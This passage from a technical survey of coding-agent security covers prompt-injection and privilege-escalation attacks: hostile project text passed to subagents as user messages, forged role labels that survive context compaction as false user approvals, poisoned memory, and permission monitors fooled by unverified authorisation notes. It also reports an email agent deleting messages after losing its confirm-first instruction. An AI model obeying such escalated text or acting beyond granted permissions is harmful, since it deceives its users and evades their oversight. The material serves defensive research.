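Automatic approval raises a similar problem. The company that He and colleagues studied eventually began approving some pull requests after an AI review alone. Whoever set that rule decided to trust a category of changes, which may be enough for routine updates, but they did not decide whether to approve an unusual change that happened to fall into the category.

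### Defences

The most direct defence is to keep secrets away from any job that handles untrusted code or text. Khan advised Cline to stop the issue-sorting agent from running commands or editing files, and never to load shared caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials. These changes would have blocked the attack he found even if the agent had followed the instructions in every malicious issue. They make builds slower and the agent less useful, but those drawbacks are worth accepting for a job that can publish software to millions of people.

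Projects can also require that someone other than the author approve each change. This works only if the author and approver are separate. An agent should have its own account with no right to approve or merge, because otherwise it may act under the same identity as the developer who is supposed to check it. Approvals should count only if they come from people the maintainers already know, because the agent in the AISI incident could easily have satisfied a rule that required any two accounts.

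Separation matters for automated reviewers as well. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed their own code in 89 cases with mathematically proven security flaws, and recognised 70 as vulnerable. Self-review is clearly better than no review. But Yang and colleagues found that a reviewer from a second vendor caught about two thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer had missed, so a different model is probably worth the extra cost for important code.

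Files that define the pipeline should have stricter protection than the rest of a project, because a change to them can affect how every later change runs. A project can require approval from a named group before anyone alters them. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) applies a similar idea when an agent hands back its work. The system decides on each changed file separately, and sensitive files need explicit consent. The list of protected files must also include build scripts, which agents often have good reason to edit. The rules for the main version must apply to the pipeline's own tokens as well as to people, or an attacker who obtains a token can skip the review.

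Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen one. The Cline attacker used a long-lived token eight days after Cline thought it had replaced them all. A credential that expired with the job would have been useless by then, and Cline has since moved its npm publishing to credentials that GitHub issues for each run. But the Gemini CLI workflow already used short-lived credentials, and their permissions were so broad that they would still have given an attacker far too much access while the job was running.

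Build provenance is a cryptographically signed record that links a published package to the source code and pipeline that produced it. StepSecurity notes that legitimate releases of Cline carried such records and version 2.3.0 did not, because somebody had published it by hand. The missing record was a strong warning sign, but npm accepted the package anyway, so provenance protects users only if their own tools refuse to install packages without it.

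Provenance also proves where a package came from, but not that it is harmless. If an attacker had used Cline's cache to alter a nightly release, the altered package would have come from Cline's real pipeline, and its provenance record could have been valid. A package could also have a valid record if it contained a harmful change that a maintainer merged by mistake. Ghosh makes the same point about Tracekit Box's signed logs, which can prove that nobody has altered the record of an agent's work, but not that the work was correct or benign.

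## Stored text that returns as an instruction

A pull request normally takes effect only after somebody merges it, but a note that an agent stores for a later session may take effect without anyone's involvement. The next session loads the note, and the model may treat it as an instruction from the user. No program runs the note as code, so its effect depends on how much authority the model gives it. That authority is a different kind of privilege from a user account's permissions, and a harness can raise it by mistake.

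### Authority by label

A harness labels each piece of text in the model's context by its source. System messages contain the product's instructions, user messages contain the user's requests, and tool results contain what the agent's tools return, such as files and web pages. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions from OpenAI, developers and users can conflict, so each has an authority level that helps the model decide which to follow. By default, tool results have no authority to instruct the model.

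AI companies train their models to respect these levels so that a model can distinguish a user's request from an instruction that an outsider has hidden in a web page. But the model can identify a text's level only by its label, so it depends on the harness to label the text correctly.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, sort the labels of different products into three levels:

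tool < user < system-effective

The system-effective level covers anything a harness places above ordinary user requests, including the standing instructions of a custom helper agent. A text's starting level depends on how it reaches the agent. An ordinary project file starts at the tool level when the agent opens it. If the harness automatically loads a file as project instructions, the file starts at the user or system-effective level. The same file can start at different levels in different products.

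Instruction privilege escalation occurs when the harness later gives text a higher level than it had on entry:

Pₖ(c) > P(c)

Here c is the text, P(c) is its level when it first reached the agent, and Pₖ(c) is its level after the harness has carried it through k more context-building steps. The condition concerns only the label, so an escalation does no harm until a model acts on the text.

In an ordinary prompt injection, the hostile text stays at the tool level, and the attacker tries to persuade the model to follow it anyway. After an escalation, the text arrives as a user or system message, so the model can follow its rules correctly and still obey the wrong party.

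### How text moves up a level

He and colleagues found this in several ordinary features of coding agents:

- Delegation lets a main agent give part of its work to a helper, called a subagent. The harness presents the task to the subagent as a user message, although the main agent wrote it and may have copied it from a project file.
- Persistent goals keep an agent working on a task over many turns. If the agent stops early, the harness typically sends the stored goal back to it as a user message.
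- Scheduled tasks store a prompt and send it to the agent at a set time, again as a user message. The delay makes it harder to trace where the prompt came from.
- Custom subagents have standing instructions that the harness loads at the system-effective level. Text from a project file can therefore rise two levels if an agent installs it as part of a custom subagent.

In each case, the harness keeps the text but not the record of its source. Similarly, a script saved by a sandboxed process does not keep the sandbox's restrictions.

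In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12 harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and found related weaknesses. They distinguish text that gains a higher message role from text that persists beyond the context where it entered. Persistent text can matter even if its role never changes, since a note from one project might influence work on another. OpenAI and Google were among the vendors that released patches.

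### Tests on six coding agents

He and colleagues first compared how one model, GPT-5.5 in Codex, handled the same request as a main agent and as a subagent. They prepared a project containing a server with an obvious backdoor. When the main agent found the request to start the server in a project file, it inspected the server and refused. When it instead passed the request to a subagent, the subagent started the server.

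This suggests that the label matters a great deal, but the label was not the only difference. The subagent started a new conversation, so it also lacked the context that had made the main agent suspicious.

The main experiment tested Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode. The researchers set 13 harmful objectives, such as stealing credentials, deleting data and giving an outsider remote control. Each agent's legitimate task was to set up a simple to-do application, and every attack began with text in the project's files. The harmful code was in plain text, so the agents had a fair chance to recognise it.

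As a baseline, the researchers tried three known attack methods that leave the text at the tool level. None achieved any of the 13 objectives in Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. Their best result was seven objectives, in Gemini CLI. Escalation through delegation achieved all 13 in all six harnesses when agents could act without review. It also achieved all 13 in the three harnesses that offer automatic permission review, where the baseline methods had achieved none.

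Each objective allowed up to ten attempts, so these totals do not mean that every attempt worked. The paper's two headline averages also measure different things:

| | Tool to user, through delegation | Tool to system, through a custom subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 97.3% | 80.3% |
| What the average counts | Cases in which the text had already reached the user level | Attempts after installation of the subagent |
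| Success over all attempts in each configuration | 31.7% to 100% | 61.9% to 100%, after installation |

About 65% of delegation attempts succeeded on average across the nine configurations. The main obstacle was getting the first agent to delegate the task, particularly in Claude Code. Once it did, the subagent nearly always complied.

The 80.3% figure needs more caution because it comes from a version in which the subagent's instructions pointed to a separate script containing the harmful behaviour and discouraged the model from inspecting it. The result therefore reflects concealment as well as the higher level. When the instructions described the harmful behaviour openly, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration, and in none of those using Claude Code. The attack also required installing the subagent, a separate step that succeeded in 46% to 100% of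 trials.

The researchers also tested persistent goals in Codex and scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They achieved every objective through all four routes, though the paper does not report how many attempts this took. It lists no patches for these findings.

### Why the permission reviewer fails too

A separate model that reviews each action works out what the user wants from the same labelled conversation. It is therefore not a fully independent safeguard, because a false label can mislead both models at once.

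In one test by He and colleagues, a Codex subagent asked for permission to run a script. The reviewer correctly recognised that the script would download and run an outside program, but allowed the action because the user appeared to have requested it. When Anthropic's classifier missed overeager actions, it often failed in the same way.

Making the reviewer better at recognising danger would therefore fix only part of the problem, because it also needs a reliable record of who asked for the action. Some harnesses hide returning goals or scheduled tasks from the reviewer. This stops the reviewer from mistaking the stored text for the user's consent, but it also hides the reason for the agent's action. The researchers tested those routes only with review switched off, so it is unclear how well the reviewer would have done.

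### Compaction

An agent can also lose track of who said what within a single conversation. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, the harness asks a model to summarise the conversation, discards the original and continues from the summary. This is called compaction, and any agent that runs long enough needs it.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) compares two ways of preparing a conversation for the summary. Some harnesses flatten it into a single string, with a written label before each message to show who sent it. A project file or web page can contain text that imitates such a label, and after flattening the summariser cannot distinguish the imitation from a real label. Other harnesses keep messages role-typed, storing each role in a separate field that the message's text cannot alter.

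Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in material for nine coding agents, then had the material summarized using each agent's real summary instructions, with 15 runs per agent spread over three models. For the five agents that flatten the conversation, the summary attributed the approval to the user in all 15 runs for pi, opencode and Aider, 14 for OpenHands and 13 for Cline. This never happened with Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code or Continue, which keep roles typed. With no failures in those 60 runs, the true rate for the role-typed group as a whole is probably below about 5%.

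The planted text often survived in the role-typed summaries, but it appeared there as something the agent had read in a document. In a separate test with pi, 87% of the planted approvals became user instructions when they came with an imitation label, compared with 6% without one. The cause is therefore mostly the harness's code. A more capable summariser might not help, because the summariser is accurately recording what looks like a user message.

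A false approval in the summary did not always lead the agent to act on it. Dabirsiaghi measured this by checking whether the agent later ran the attacker's command:

| Test | With the false approval | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| pi, conversation of about 26,000 tokens | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| pi, conversation of about 263,000 tokens | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The other four flattening harnesses, long sessions | 7 of 20 | 0 of 12 |
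| The complete pi product, with a scripted user | 3 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process. The rate was lower in longer conversations because the agent was more cautious when the approval was a small part of a long summary. The lower rate does not show that the agent detected the forgery, because a genuine approval from the user had exactly the same effect as the forged one at both lengths.

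In the test of the complete product, the agent had refused the command before compaction. In one recorded run, the summary kept all of the agent's security concerns but falsely added that the user had now approved the command. The user then asked a neutral question about what to do next, and the agent ran the command. In a sixth run, without the false approval, the agent ran the command before any compaction, so it did not always refuse on its own.

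The agent's earlier objections can protect it if the summary keeps them. In a staged test with a thorough security check already in the conversation, the agent ran the command in only one of 40 runs with planted text, even though the summary usually kept the false approval. Agents also refused every time the command would have stolen credentials. All the tests in which agents ran commands used OpenAI models, and the staged ones used a simple agent with no sandbox or approval prompts. The numbers are small, so they are better evidence that the attack works than of how often it works.

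### Typed roles as a remedy

Dabirsiaghi's simplest repair for the five affected harnesses is to neutralise anything in untrusted text that looks like a role label before flattening the conversation. Keeping the roles typed avoids the problem altogether. Dabirsiaghi reported the flaw to all five projects, and the paper lists no patches.

A harness can also check the finished summary. It still has the user's real messages in memory, so ordinary code can compare them with every claim that the summary attributes to the user. If a claim resembles the untrusted material more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote, the code keeps it in the summary but removes the attribution. This caught 77% of the false approvals and removed the attribution from 2% of legitimate content. An earlier version that required an exact match with the user's words removed it from at least 72%, because good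 summaries paraphrase.

The check is a useful second layer, but the legitimate content came from only four sessions, and no attacker has yet tried to evade it. An instruction telling the summariser to beware of injections did much worse, stopping about 13% of the false approvals with a Claude model and 25% with a GPT model.

Typed roles do not solve the wider problem. Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code all resisted the compaction attack, but the delegation attacks by He and colleagues succeeded in all three. A typed role prevents text from changing its own label, but it does not stop the harness from assigning the wrong label, as happens when the harness passes a task to a subagent as a user message.

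A harness could give delegated tasks and summaries their own roles, as Dabirsiaghi recommends for summaries. It should not treat every delegated task as untrusted, because most carry out what the user asked for, and a subagent that ignored them would be useless. Passing along the user's original request with the task would probably work better, because a subagent or reviewer could then compare the two. He and colleagues did not test any such defence.

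### Memory as a source of permission

Many agents also keep a memory between sessions. It may record what the agent is allowed to do as well as facts about the user, and a mistake in those records can create a permission nobody granted.

This can happen without an attacker. Cerruti and colleagues describe a February 2026 case in which an owner had told an email agent to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction during compaction and deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review.

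The paper introduces a test, EAL-Bench, to measure such errors. One model reads the history of an invented organisation and writes a memory. A second model later receives a request and the memory, but not the history. A hidden ledger records what the organisation has actually authorised. In one example, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then limits the permission to lunches. Later, a record in the purchasing system lists the supplier under both lunches and refreshments. The first model mistakes this for a wider permission when it writes the memory, and the second model orders refreshments.

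The researchers tested seven memory writers and two acting models on tasks in procurement, cybersecurity and finance. When the writer saw the whole history at once and stored permissions as structured records, the agents took 0.8% of the unauthorised actions they had the chance to take. When the writer updated its memory a little at a time, as a long-running agent would, the rate rose to 27.7%. With free-text memory, it rose from 1.3% to 14.9%.

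In the worst case, the memory wrongly listed 45.4% of unauthorised requests as authorised. Once it contained a false permission, the acting model used it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected only the memory, this happened in one of 390 trials. The fault was therefore in the memory rather than the acting model.

Some writers treated a casual restatement of an old permission as a new one. Others failed to save a legitimate withdrawal, so the old permission stayed in place. Agents could also create permissions from their own past behaviour. When the researchers fed an agent's action log back into its memory, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with four in a control test.

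Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, examined a narrower error, in which memory keeps a claim but loses its source. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same claim came from the user in one conversation and, in the other, from a source that could not authorise the later action, such as a document or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions on each of seven models and found the error in 48 of the 49 combinations. The other combination avoided the error only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims.

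Agents then received memories with the source removed. They acted on 50.3% of the unauthorised claims and 49.4% of the authorised ones, so they had no useful way to tell the two apart. Describing the source in ordinary words reduced the rate for unauthorised claims only to 40.5%. Labelling each memory with what it could authorise reduced it to 5.8%, and combining the label with the description reduced it to 2.7%.

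Safety monitors have the same weakness. Hu's *Silence Is Endorsement* gave monitors a note saying an action had been authorised, with or without a warning that nobody had verified the authorisation. Removing the warning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's approval of risky actions from 6% to 98.5%. In a separate check, models that shortened notes for storage lost the meaning of the warning in 36% to 90% of cases. Most of Hu's models were small and fairly old, so newer ones may keep such warnings more often.

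Attackers can place a document in a store that several agents share. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested documents that looked like company policy and led agents to include forbidden customer details in reports. An existing defence labelled untrustworthy text within a session, but lost the label between sessions in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Saving the label with the document blocked 107 of the 110 attacks.

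The cause can also be hard to recognise afterwards. Ahad and colleagues applied an existing method for diagnosing failures to 64 harmful cases, and it attributed all of them to the model. Retraining the model in response would leave the document in place.

### Blocking false permissions without refusing real ones

An agent that refused everything would never act on a false permission. A safeguard therefore has to be judged by what it still allows. The results from Cerruti and colleagues show how large the cost can be:

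| Safeguard | Unauthorised actions taken | Legitimate actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only permissions whose cited sources could all grant them | 23.5% → 7.3% | 93.1% → 53.2% |
| Record each change in a log and let code work out the current permissions | 23.4% → 9.3% | 93.0% → 68.6% |
| Tell the writer to record only what an authorised person granted | 27.7% → 13.5% | 94.5% → 92.2% |
| Rebuild the memory from the full history after every three updates | 27.7% → 4.3% | 94.5% → 96.0% |

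The starting figures differ because the comparisons weight the three fields differently. The source filter blocked so much legitimate work partly because it deleted real permissions that also cited a colleague with no power to grant them. Telling the writer to be careful had little apparent downside on average, but in cybersecurity it nearly doubled unauthorised actions, from 10.5% to 20.4%, because the writers more often failed to save legitimate changes.

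Rebuilding gave the best balance, but the writer had to read up to three times as much text. New errors can also enter soon after a rebuild. In one procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. A sensible compromise might be to rebuild just before an important action, if the agent has kept the full history.

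Zhan and colleagues found a much better trade-off. In their complete system, a model identified the source of each memory, and code turned that source into a label that stayed with the memory. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while the agents completed about 40% of legitimate tasks with or without labels. Completion was low mainly because the memory writer often left out necessary information, which labels cannot restore. By contrast, giving every memory the label of the least trusted source in the conversation cut both authorised and unauthorised actions to 5.1%.

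The two studies are compatible because they asked different questions. Zhan and colleagues asked who had made a single claim, while Cerruti and colleagues also asked whether a permission was still in force and exactly what it covered. A record can correctly name an approver but omit that the approver later changed their mind. Source labels are therefore useful, but an agent that handles changing permissions also needs an accurate record of each change.

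*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* proposes a rule that addresses part of this. A summary may preserve information, but no claim in it may have more authority than its least trusted source. Only a confirmation that the platform has recorded can raise that authority, and only for the same user, target, type of risk and scope. In the paper's tests on older, small models, no unauthorised high-risk action passed a check based on this rule. This result depends on the platform's records being correct, which they are not when a harness mislabels a delegated task.

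### Is this the same as laundering through files?

Stored text that returns as an instruction is privilege laundering in some cases. Suppose an agent that can edit only a project folder schedules a task for another session, which will run that night with an administrator's access. The harness presents the task as the administrator's request, and the night session deletes system files. This meets all four conditions of the working definition, with the stored task as the artifact and the night session as the later executor. The only difference from the nightly script is that a model carries out the text instead of a shell.

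Many of the experiments fit privilege laundering less well. In He and colleagues' tests without permission review, the main agent could already have run the harmful command. Escalation overcame the model's refusal but gave the agent no new permission. An outsider used the agent's authority, which makes the agent a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. With review on, the agent needed approval to run the command, and a false user message supplied it. This is much closer to privilege laundering, because the harness allowed an action that nobody with the right to decide had approved.

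Compaction cases divide in the same way. If an agent has no approval requirement, a false approval in the summary changes only what it will do, because its permissions stay the same. If the user had told it to ask first, the false approval would remove a real limit on its authority. The ordering example from Cerruti and colleagues also fits the definition, since the purchasing tool accepted a purchase the organisation had not authorised.

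A scheduler runs a changed script every time, whereas a model may hesitate, as pi did in most of the long conversations. Laundering through text is therefore less reliable for an attacker. It is also harder for a defender to rule out, because an administrator can look up exactly what a user account may do but has no such list of what a model will do when it treats the user as having agreed.

Typed roles and memory labels help only with text. Restricting the later session's actions helps in both cases, because the restrictions apply regardless of what the model treats as true. For example, Codex's default sandbox has no network access, so it would have blocked the download in Dabirsiaghi's tests even if a false approval had reached the agent's memory.

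## Taint tracking and provenance

A label that stays with a stored memory can stop an agent from treating a stranger's claim as its user's permission. Taint tracking extends this idea to all data. It gives each item an integrity label that records how trustworthy the item's origin is. It then keeps the label attached as programs copy and transform the data, and checks it before a sensitive action. In the nightly-script example, the label would have to last from the agent's afternoon edit to the administrator's midnight job.

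### Denning's rule for combined data

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out the theory behind most later systems. Every stored item belongs to a security class, such as public or secret, and a flow relation states which classes may pass information to which others. If a program computes something from a and b and stores the result in c, the following must hold:

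class(a) ⊕ class(b) → class(c)

A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. A ⊕ B is the least restricted class that both A and B may flow into. A total computed from a public figure and a secret one is therefore secret, and the program may not save it in a public file.

Denning shows that, under mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, meaning that any two classes have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. As a result, if every step obeys the flow relation, so does any sequence of steps. A monitor can therefore check each step as it happens.

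Denning mainly discusses keeping secrets. For integrity, the corresponding rule is that derived data takes the lowest level among its inputs:

level(result) = min(level(a), level(b))

If an agent writes a script using both its user's request and a stranger's web page, the script gets the web page's trust level, the lower of the two. Some recent papers rank "untrusted" highest and take the maximum, which gives the same result.

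The model deliberately leaves out one matter that privilege laundering depends on, namely control over which code a process may run.

### Biba's rules and the nightly script

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, treats running a file as a way of reading it, because a program gets its instructions from the file. It also describes a case much like the nightly script. A critical logistics program may use a shared library routine, and if someone less trusted alters that routine, the program can misbehave even if nobody has changed the program itself.

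Every program s and file o has an integrity level, written il(s) or il(o). Under the strict integrity policy, levels are fixed and a program may:

- read or run a file only if il(s) ≤ il(o)
- change a file only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

The low-water-mark policy keeps the rule about changing files but lets a program read anything. Reading then lowers the program's own level:

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

Suppose the administrator's job and the system folder have a high level, while the agent and the project folder have a low one.

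| Event | Strict integrity | Low-water mark |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits the script | Allowed | Allowed |
| The job tries to run the script | Refused | Allowed, but the job drops to the low level |
| The script tries to delete system files | Never happens | Refused |
| The script tidies the project folder | Never happens | Allowed |

Both policies prevent the laundered deletion. The strict policy would block the script even if the agent had never edited it, because the script's fixed level reflects who could have written it, not who did. The low-water mark leaves the job with only the access it shares with the agent, much as Gallo's rule for events with several causes would.

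Delay does not affect the low-water mark. MITRE's report proves that if information passes from one file to another through any chain of programs and files, the last file's level cannot exceed the first's.

The same report describes this policy's behavior as "rather disagreeable". After a program reads one low-level file, it can no longer change the high-level files it needs unless it starts again. If the nightly job also has legitimate system work to do, an administrator could avoid some of this trouble by having the job do that work from a protected file before it runs the project's script.

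Another variant lets a program change a higher-level file and then lowers the file's level. MITRE objects that this reveals improper changes but doesn't prevent them. The objection is weaker for a script under version control, because somebody can restore the old version. If this variant were combined with the strict rule for running files, the agent could edit the script, but the job wouldn't run until somebody had reviewed the edit. On nights when the agent had changed nothing, the job would run normally.

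The review would be an endorsement, which in this setting raises the script's label. Every useful system needs some form of endorsement, because under these rules nothing else can raise a label.

The agent's starting integrity level also matters. A Purdue University lecture points out that the low-water-mark models assume programs pick up low-integrity information only from what they read. An overeager agent breaks that assumption because it can write a harmful line without having read anything hostile. To prevent privilege laundering whatever its cause, a system has to treat the agent itself as a source of low-integrity data.

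### Labels in the agent's plan and data

Some defences against prompt injection keep the labels inside the agent's own software. One is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend it, explains how it separates planning from reading:

1. A planning model sees only the user's trusted request and writes a plan as restricted Python code.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
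3. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted document, a quarantined model with no access to tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, with a tag that determines how the plan may use it.

Hidden instructions in the document can change that variable's value, but they cannot reach the planning model or add steps to the plan.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. FIDES gives the whole conversation the label of the least trusted item in it. When a tool returns less trusted text, FIDES puts the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. It can also read the text, but doing so lowers the conversation's label. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against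 a policy, which typically allows a consequential action only in a trusted conversation.

Some tasks require the agent to learn something from untrusted text before it can decide what to do. For example, a user might ask it to check some emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. FIDES can ask a quarantined model a question that allows only yes or no as an answer. The answer still comes from untrusted text, but a policy may include a small endorsement that accepts it, because one bit cannot carry an instruction.

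Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to add the deletion step to the nightly script. If the agent opens the page under FIDES, FIDES marks its conversation as untrusted, and the policy can refuse the edit. This is a good place to intervene because the script stays unchanged and the administrator's job needs no special protection.

However, CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user, the planning model and the tools as trusted. If the agent adds the step on its own initiative, the edit carries no untrusted label and goes through. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, likewise say that such labels can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not against a model's own errors. Both systems therefore address only one of the three causes of privilege laundering.

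The labels also disappear too early because FIDES erases them at the end of each run, according to *MemLineage* (2026). Within a run, FIDES's formal model can label a file when a tool writes it and recover the label when another tool reads it. But cron does not read the agent's variables, so the nightly job has no record of where the new line came from.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, which researchers can combine with prompt injections. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a plain agent. With the checks on, no real injection succeeded against any of the designs. The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work:

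| Tasks completed, no attack | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered part of the loss in three settings but made travel tasks harder, mostly because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so some of the loss should shrink as models improve. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

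Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30% on AgentDojo, but they argue that the usual comparison is unfair because the protected agent gets no human help, while the unprotected one would in practice need a person to approve every consequential action. They therefore measured how many tasks each design completed without any approval. With o3-mini, a plain agent completed 24.3%, the same agent with labels 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. Their own design, Prudentia, which gives the model the policies so that it can plan around them, completed 59.1%.

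With approvals allowed and a different model, o4-mini, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals. On the WASP benchmark, it blocked every attack without approvals and completed at least as many tasks as a plain agent. The WASP tasks were only to comment on a post or upvote it, so the agent never had to act on what the post said.

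Coding is probably a harder case than either benchmark. A coding agent reads source code, error messages and test results to decide what to change, and much of that text may come from outsiders. The agent usually cannot store the text in a variable without reading it, and a yes-or-no answer about it will seldom be enough to fix a bug.

### Labels rebuilt from the agent's history

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that examines an agent's logs after a run to try to determine whether untrusted content reached a sensitive action. It builds a graph of what the agent read, stored, retrieved and did. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves its taint label too, and restores the label when a later session retrieves the item.

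For each sensitive action, it then looks for signs of influence, starting with the cheapest test:

1. It checks for a unique marker that it earlier attached to the untrusted text.
2. It looks for overlapping wording.
3. It compares meanings, in case the agent rewrote the text.
4. It repeats the comparison with small pieces of the source, because one harmful paragraph may be lost in a long page.
5. If none of this finds a link, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action if a neutral placeholder had replaced the untrusted text.

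Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content should influence the action in half of the scenarios and should not in the other half. NeuroTaint scored an F1 of 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases found).

The gap overstates NeuroTaint's advantage. The researchers designed the benchmark around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for, and they used FIDES, which is meant to block actions, as a detector. A detector that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would have scored 0.667, higher than FIDES did. FIDES also raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which may be due more to how the researchers connected it than to its design. On two older benchmarks, which measure unsafe actions instead of information flow, the systems scored almost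 the same.

NeuroTaint's own result is still useful evidence that an auditor can recover many flows that leave no copied text. NeuroTaint correctly identified 37 of the 40 cases in which untrusted content changed the agent's decision without appearing in the action. The main test used GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, F1 fell to 0.678, mainly because recall fell to 0.547. Some of the apparent misses are probably not failures, since a stronger agent may refuse the action, leaving no flow to find.

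NeuroTaint can connect Monday's memory entry to Thursday's email only because the agent framework logs both. The framework does not log what cron runs, so in the nightly-script example, NeuroTaint could record the agent's edit but not the deletion.

### Labels in the operating system

An operating system is better placed to follow a file from one program to another, because both programs must ask it for access. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, use small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel to mark an agent's process and everything it influences. The mark spreads in four ways:

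- A marked process passes it to any process it starts.
- A marked process passes it to any ordinary file it writes.
- A marked file passes it to any process that reads it.
- A marked process passes it to its parent when it ends.

The rule for reading files resembles Biba's low-water mark, except that Agent-Warden removes no permissions. Agent-Warden also starts by marking the agent itself, so the cause of an edit does not matter, whether it was an injection, a model doing more than it was asked, or an accident.

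In the main test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A separate monitoring script, which the agent had not started, later read the file through a helper program. An ordinary application log could not trace the chain past this point. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each of four setups, covering two types of processor and two ways of storing the marks. On a synthetic workload of rapid process and file operations, it increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

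These results show that the mechanism works on one planned chain, but not how many false connections it would produce on a developer's machine after a week of normal use. The prototype does not follow information through local sockets, so it would miss the request in the Docker case. It also records file reads, writes and renames, but not deletions, so for the nightly script it would show that the administrator's shell had read the agent's file, but not which files the shell then removed.

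The marks exist only in memory, so they are lost if the computer restarts between the agent's edit and the nightly job. A severe memory shortage can also erase them. Cui and colleagues suggest storing the marks on disk, which would be somewhat slower.

| System | What carries the label | Follows a file? | Follows a later session? | Follows a different program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Variables in the running plan | Not by itself | No | No |
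| FIDES | The conversation, variables and tool data | Within one run, through labelled tools | No | No |
| NeuroTaint | A graph built from the agent's logs | Yes, if the log covers both uses | Yes | Only if that program is logged too |
| Agent-Warden | Processes and files in the Linux kernel | Yes | Yes, until something erases the marks | Yes, on the same machine |

Combining them looks more promising than using any one alone. The kernel can track the script through to the administrator's job, but it cannot distinguish a user's request from a stranger's instructions inside the agent's conversation. FIDES can, but it stops tracking the script once the run ends.

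### When everything becomes tainted

Critics of taint tracking have long argued that labels spread until they mean very little. An agent that reads one outside file may taint everything it writes for the rest of the session, and any program that uses those files may then taint its own output. *Kairos* (2026) accepts much of this spread. It requires every location an agent writes to to inherit the labels of everything the agent has read, so that saving data and loading it again cannot remove a label. This rule is safe but crude, because a file becomes untrusted even if the agent only fixes a spelling mistake in it after reading a web page.

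One response is to pass on a label only when the labelled text affected the output. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which messages influenced a model's response, then generates the response again from those messages alone, so the new response needs only their labels. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that selective labelling of this kind matches the stricter method in at least 85% of cases, while tainting considerably less. The remaining cases matter because an attacker will look for text that affects the output without being detected.

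An agent's label may spread to nearly every file in a project, but this is less of a problem for privilege laundering because most of those files never reach a program with more authority than the agent. A system could check the label only when a more privileged process is about to run a file. That would produce far fewer warnings, though still many on a machine where the editor and build tools constantly run the agent's work outside its sandbox.

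### Influence without copied text

Information can also flow without being copied. Denning calls this an implicit flow and gives the example "if a is zero, set b to zero." If b was not zero before, anyone who later reads b can tell whether a was zero, even if the program never changed b.

The same thing can happen across two programs. In another of Denning's examples, one process changes a shared value or leaves it alone, depending on a secret. A second process, which starts later, can work out the secret by checking the value. When the first process writes nothing, the value gets no label, and the system no longer has the first process's own label by the time the second begins. A nightly job that checks whether some file exists has much the same problem, because the agent can affect it by not creating the file.

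Denning proposes analysing a program in advance and labelling everything it could have changed. This is feasible for a short program with a few variables, but for an agent with a shell, it could mean labelling everything in its writable folders.

FIDES handles one important kind of implicit influence. Once the model has opened an untrusted page, every action it proposes inherits the page's label, even if the action repeats no words from the page. Costa and colleagues state that their guarantee covers direct flows, but not everything someone could infer from which actions the agent takes. They argue that a stronger guarantee would forbid too much useful work.

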